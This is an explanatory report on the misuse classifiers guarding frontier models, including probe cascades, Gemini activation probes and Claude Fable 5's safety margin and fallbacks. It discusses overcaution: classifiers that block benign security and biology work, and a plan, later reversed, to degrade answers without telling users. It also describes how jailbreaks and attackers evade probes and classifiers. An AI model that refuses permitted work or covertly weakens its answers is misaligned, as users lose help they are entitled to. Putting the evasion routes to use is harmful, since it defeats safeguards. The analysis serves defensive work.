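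The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
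| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with the probe uses about 1/40 of the compute of the exchange classifier and 1/29 of the compute of the separate classifiers. If the separate classifiers add 23% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original ones did, the cascade would add less than 1%. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

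Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%. Most of that drop came before they added the probe and the cascade, since their rebuilt version of the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The two systems in the middle of the table refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, although these would be a small share if attacks are very rare.

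The red-team results are good, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the newer systems. At the vulnerability rate found for the cascade of two language models, about half of red-team efforts this size would find one or none. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. However, the systems protected different Claude models, and the target questions and rewards changed between rounds. In 1,736 hours of testing, no one found a jailbreak that extracted all eight answers from the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

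### Gemini's probes and long prompts

Google DeepMind used a similar approach for cyberattacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble ordinary defensive security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these probes read only the user's input. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

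Fomin's probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. For Gemini, the hardest change was from short prompts to long ones. Training on long prompts cost over ten times as much, so the team trained on short ones, but existing probe designs trained this way failed on long prompts. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, just as ordinary perplexity dilutes the signal from a short garbled passage.

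An *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight most, but it flagged too many long benign prompts, so Kramár and colleagues tried two designs based on maxima. *MultiMax* computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the prompt, and adds these up. The other design averages scores within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. Neither lets surrounding text dilute a harmful passage, and MultiMax was more accurate on long prompts than the earlier designs. In principle, though, a longer prompt makes a high maximum more likely by chance, as with windowed perplexity.

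The team chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of false-positive and miss rates on validation data, with the largest weight on false positives in traffic unrelated to security. The validation data came from a different distribution than the test data, a precaution many of the studies in earlier sections did not take.

The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade did better still. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score s:

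- if s ≤ τ₁, pass the prompt
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language model
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt

One such cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Another outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult, and the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

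### A cascade in numbers

Anthropic's system sends even the exchanges with the highest probe scores to the second-stage classifier, while the Gemini cascade flags them immediately. The table below uses invented figures to show the effect of this difference for a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 of them malicious. The last two columns give the share of prompts in each row that the second-stage classifier would flag.

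| Probe score | Share of benign prompts | Share of malicious prompts | Classifier flags, benign | Classifier flags, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to τ₁ | 94.5% | 4% | 0.05% | 50% |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | 5.4% | 36% | 1% | 85% |
| τ₂ or above | 0.1% | 60% | 10% | 95% |

If the classifier makes the final decision on everything above τ₁, the cascade detects 0.36 × 85% + 0.60 × 95% = 87.6% of attacks. Its false-positive rate is 5.4% × 1% + 0.1% × 10% = 0.064%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

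| Filter | Prompts the classifier reads | Detection rate | FPR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, threshold τ₁ | 0 | 96% | 5.5% | 54,945 |
| Probe alone, threshold τ₂ | 0 | 60% | 0.10% | 999 |
| Classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 89.6% | 0.11% | 1,111 |
| Cascade, one threshold | 55,905 | 87.6% | 0.064% | 639 |
| Cascade, two thresholds | 54,306 | 90.6% | 0.15% | 1,538 |

In the one-threshold cascade, the classifier reads less than 6% of the text it would read if used alone, and the detection rate falls by two percentage points. The cascade raises fewer false alarms because both detectors must flag a benign prompt to cause one. With two thresholds, the cascade flags the prompts that the probe scores highest without running the classifier on them. This catches 30 more attacks but adds about 900 false alarms, and it saves very little reading because few prompts score that high.

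Neither cascade can catch the 4% of attacks that score below τ₁, because the probe doesn't pass them to the better classifier. An attacker who learns to fool the probe can therefore bypass that classifier.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for approved users. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic reported at launch that an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

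Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this range of requests the *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin protects against jailbreaks that lower a request's score. In a hypothetical example, harmful requests normally score at least 0.8, and a jailbreak can lower that score by up to 0.4. A threshold just under 0.8 stops undisguised harmful requests but misses many jailbroken ones. A threshold just under 0.4 stops both but also blocks every benign request that scores between 0.4 and 0.8. A weak jailbreak may then let through only requests that originally scored within the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous.

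In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divided security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
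| Benign | Debugging, applying patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

Refusing to help an authorised penetration tester is correct under this policy, but the tester would call it a false positive. Anthropic notes that whether work in the second category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Better training would not resolve the disagreement, because the same prompt could come from an authorised or an unauthorised user. Anthropic therefore verifies users and gives approved ones a version with looser safeguards.

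### How often Fable's safeguards intervene

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the user usually gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which covers a narrower set of topics and is measured per exchange rather than per session. If every session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to trigger a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic meant to divert, so it is not a false-positive rate.

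An average over all users can also hide a high rate in one profession. If 2% of sessions concerned security and half of those fell back, while 1% of the others did, the overall rate would be only about 2%. SC Media reported that security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, described blocks on benign tasks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that terms central to defensive work, such as CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), frequently triggered the fallback. This resembles the behavior of the guard models that reacted to single alarming phrases. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity tasks. It adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can cause a block.

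DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond also fell, from 93% to 56%, if blocked questions counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions.

### Retuning from June to November 2026

The first change came after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government then applied export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June. Before the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more benign coding and debugging requests.

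Later changes went the other way:

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer for cybersecurity, 40% for biology) |

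If these reductions multiply, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did in the summer, and about 9% as many biology requests as at launch. This is a rough estimate because the measurements cover different products.

A developer can reduce blocks by raising the threshold, improving the classifier or deciding that more requests are acceptable. Raising the threshold alone cannot improve detection and usually reduces it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mostly describes the second method. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. It then spelled out the benign uses in detail, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

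The September change was partly a change in policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the result as 60% fewer false positives, but attributes part of it to the decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, so some of the requests that no longer trigger the classifier had been correctly blocked under the old rules. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards for Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If that is true, a higher threshold cannot fully explain the fall in blocks.

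### How a fallback changes the best threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, C the cost of flagging a benign request, and B the harm prevented by flagging a malicious one. Flagging is worthwhile if p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, that is, if

p > C / (B + C)

Replacing a refusal with a fallback lowers C because a user with a legitimate question still gets an answer, but it also lowers B because an attacker gets one too. The values of C and B in this table are invented, and the last column gives the likelihood ratio that a prompt needs if one in a thousand prompts is malicious.

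| Response to a flag | C | B | Flag if p exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Weaker model that could do a fifth of the harm | 2 | 800 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Weaker model that could do nine-tenths of the harm | 2 | 100 | 2.0% | 20 |

If the fallback model is much less dangerous than the main model, the operator should flag requests four times as readily as with refusals. If the fallback is almost as dangerous, the threshold should be higher than for refusals, because diverting the request prevents little harm. A fallback justifies a lower threshold only if it reduces C by a larger factor than B.

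The Amazon report is an example of a small B. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so diverting those requests to Opus 4.8 would have prevented very little. The same reasoning makes it easier to justify letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, at least those that weaker models can find.

Independent tests give some idea of C. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. A refusal would have scored zero. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point difference is only a rough measure of what a user loses.

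A fallback also gives attackers a second model to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the Fable 5.1 system card, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests occurred on the fallback model. The fallback therefore needs its own safeguards, and Opus has them.

Attackers can see from the notice which prompts triggered the classifier and adjust the next one. Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable's help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made those fallbacks visible. Hidden interventions give attackers less to learn from, but users who don't know that their answer was worse cannot report a false alarm. Anthropic now makes probing more expensive by charging for some requests that it blocks before any output.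 It charges only for biology, copying attempts and language-model development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes a fallback, in which classifiers reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users can regain access to the coding model by verifying their identity.

Human review of a flagged request takes the reviewer's time whether or not the request is malicious. Suppose a review costs c, and the reviewer stops a share r of the malicious requests without blocking any benign ones. A review is then worthwhile if p > c / (r × B). With c = 3, r = 0.9 and B = 1,000, the threshold is 0.33%, again well below the one for refusals. In practice, there may be too few reviewers to read every request above that threshold. The one-threshold cascade above sends 55,905 prompts to its second stage, and reading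 them at two minutes each would take people more than 1,800 hours.

### Outlier scores at the laboratories

In these accounts, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not report using an outlier score in production. OpenAI has described a first stage that detects whether a conversation is about biology, but Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a topic classifier, which does not measure how unusual a prompt is. Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against prompt injections on Gemini 2.0, with poor results.

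The laboratories may still use outlier scores without saying so, since companies have reasons to keep parts of their defences secret. Anthropic also mentions offline monitoring and analysis of past misuse patterns, but does not describe its methods. Either could include a search for unusual behaviour.
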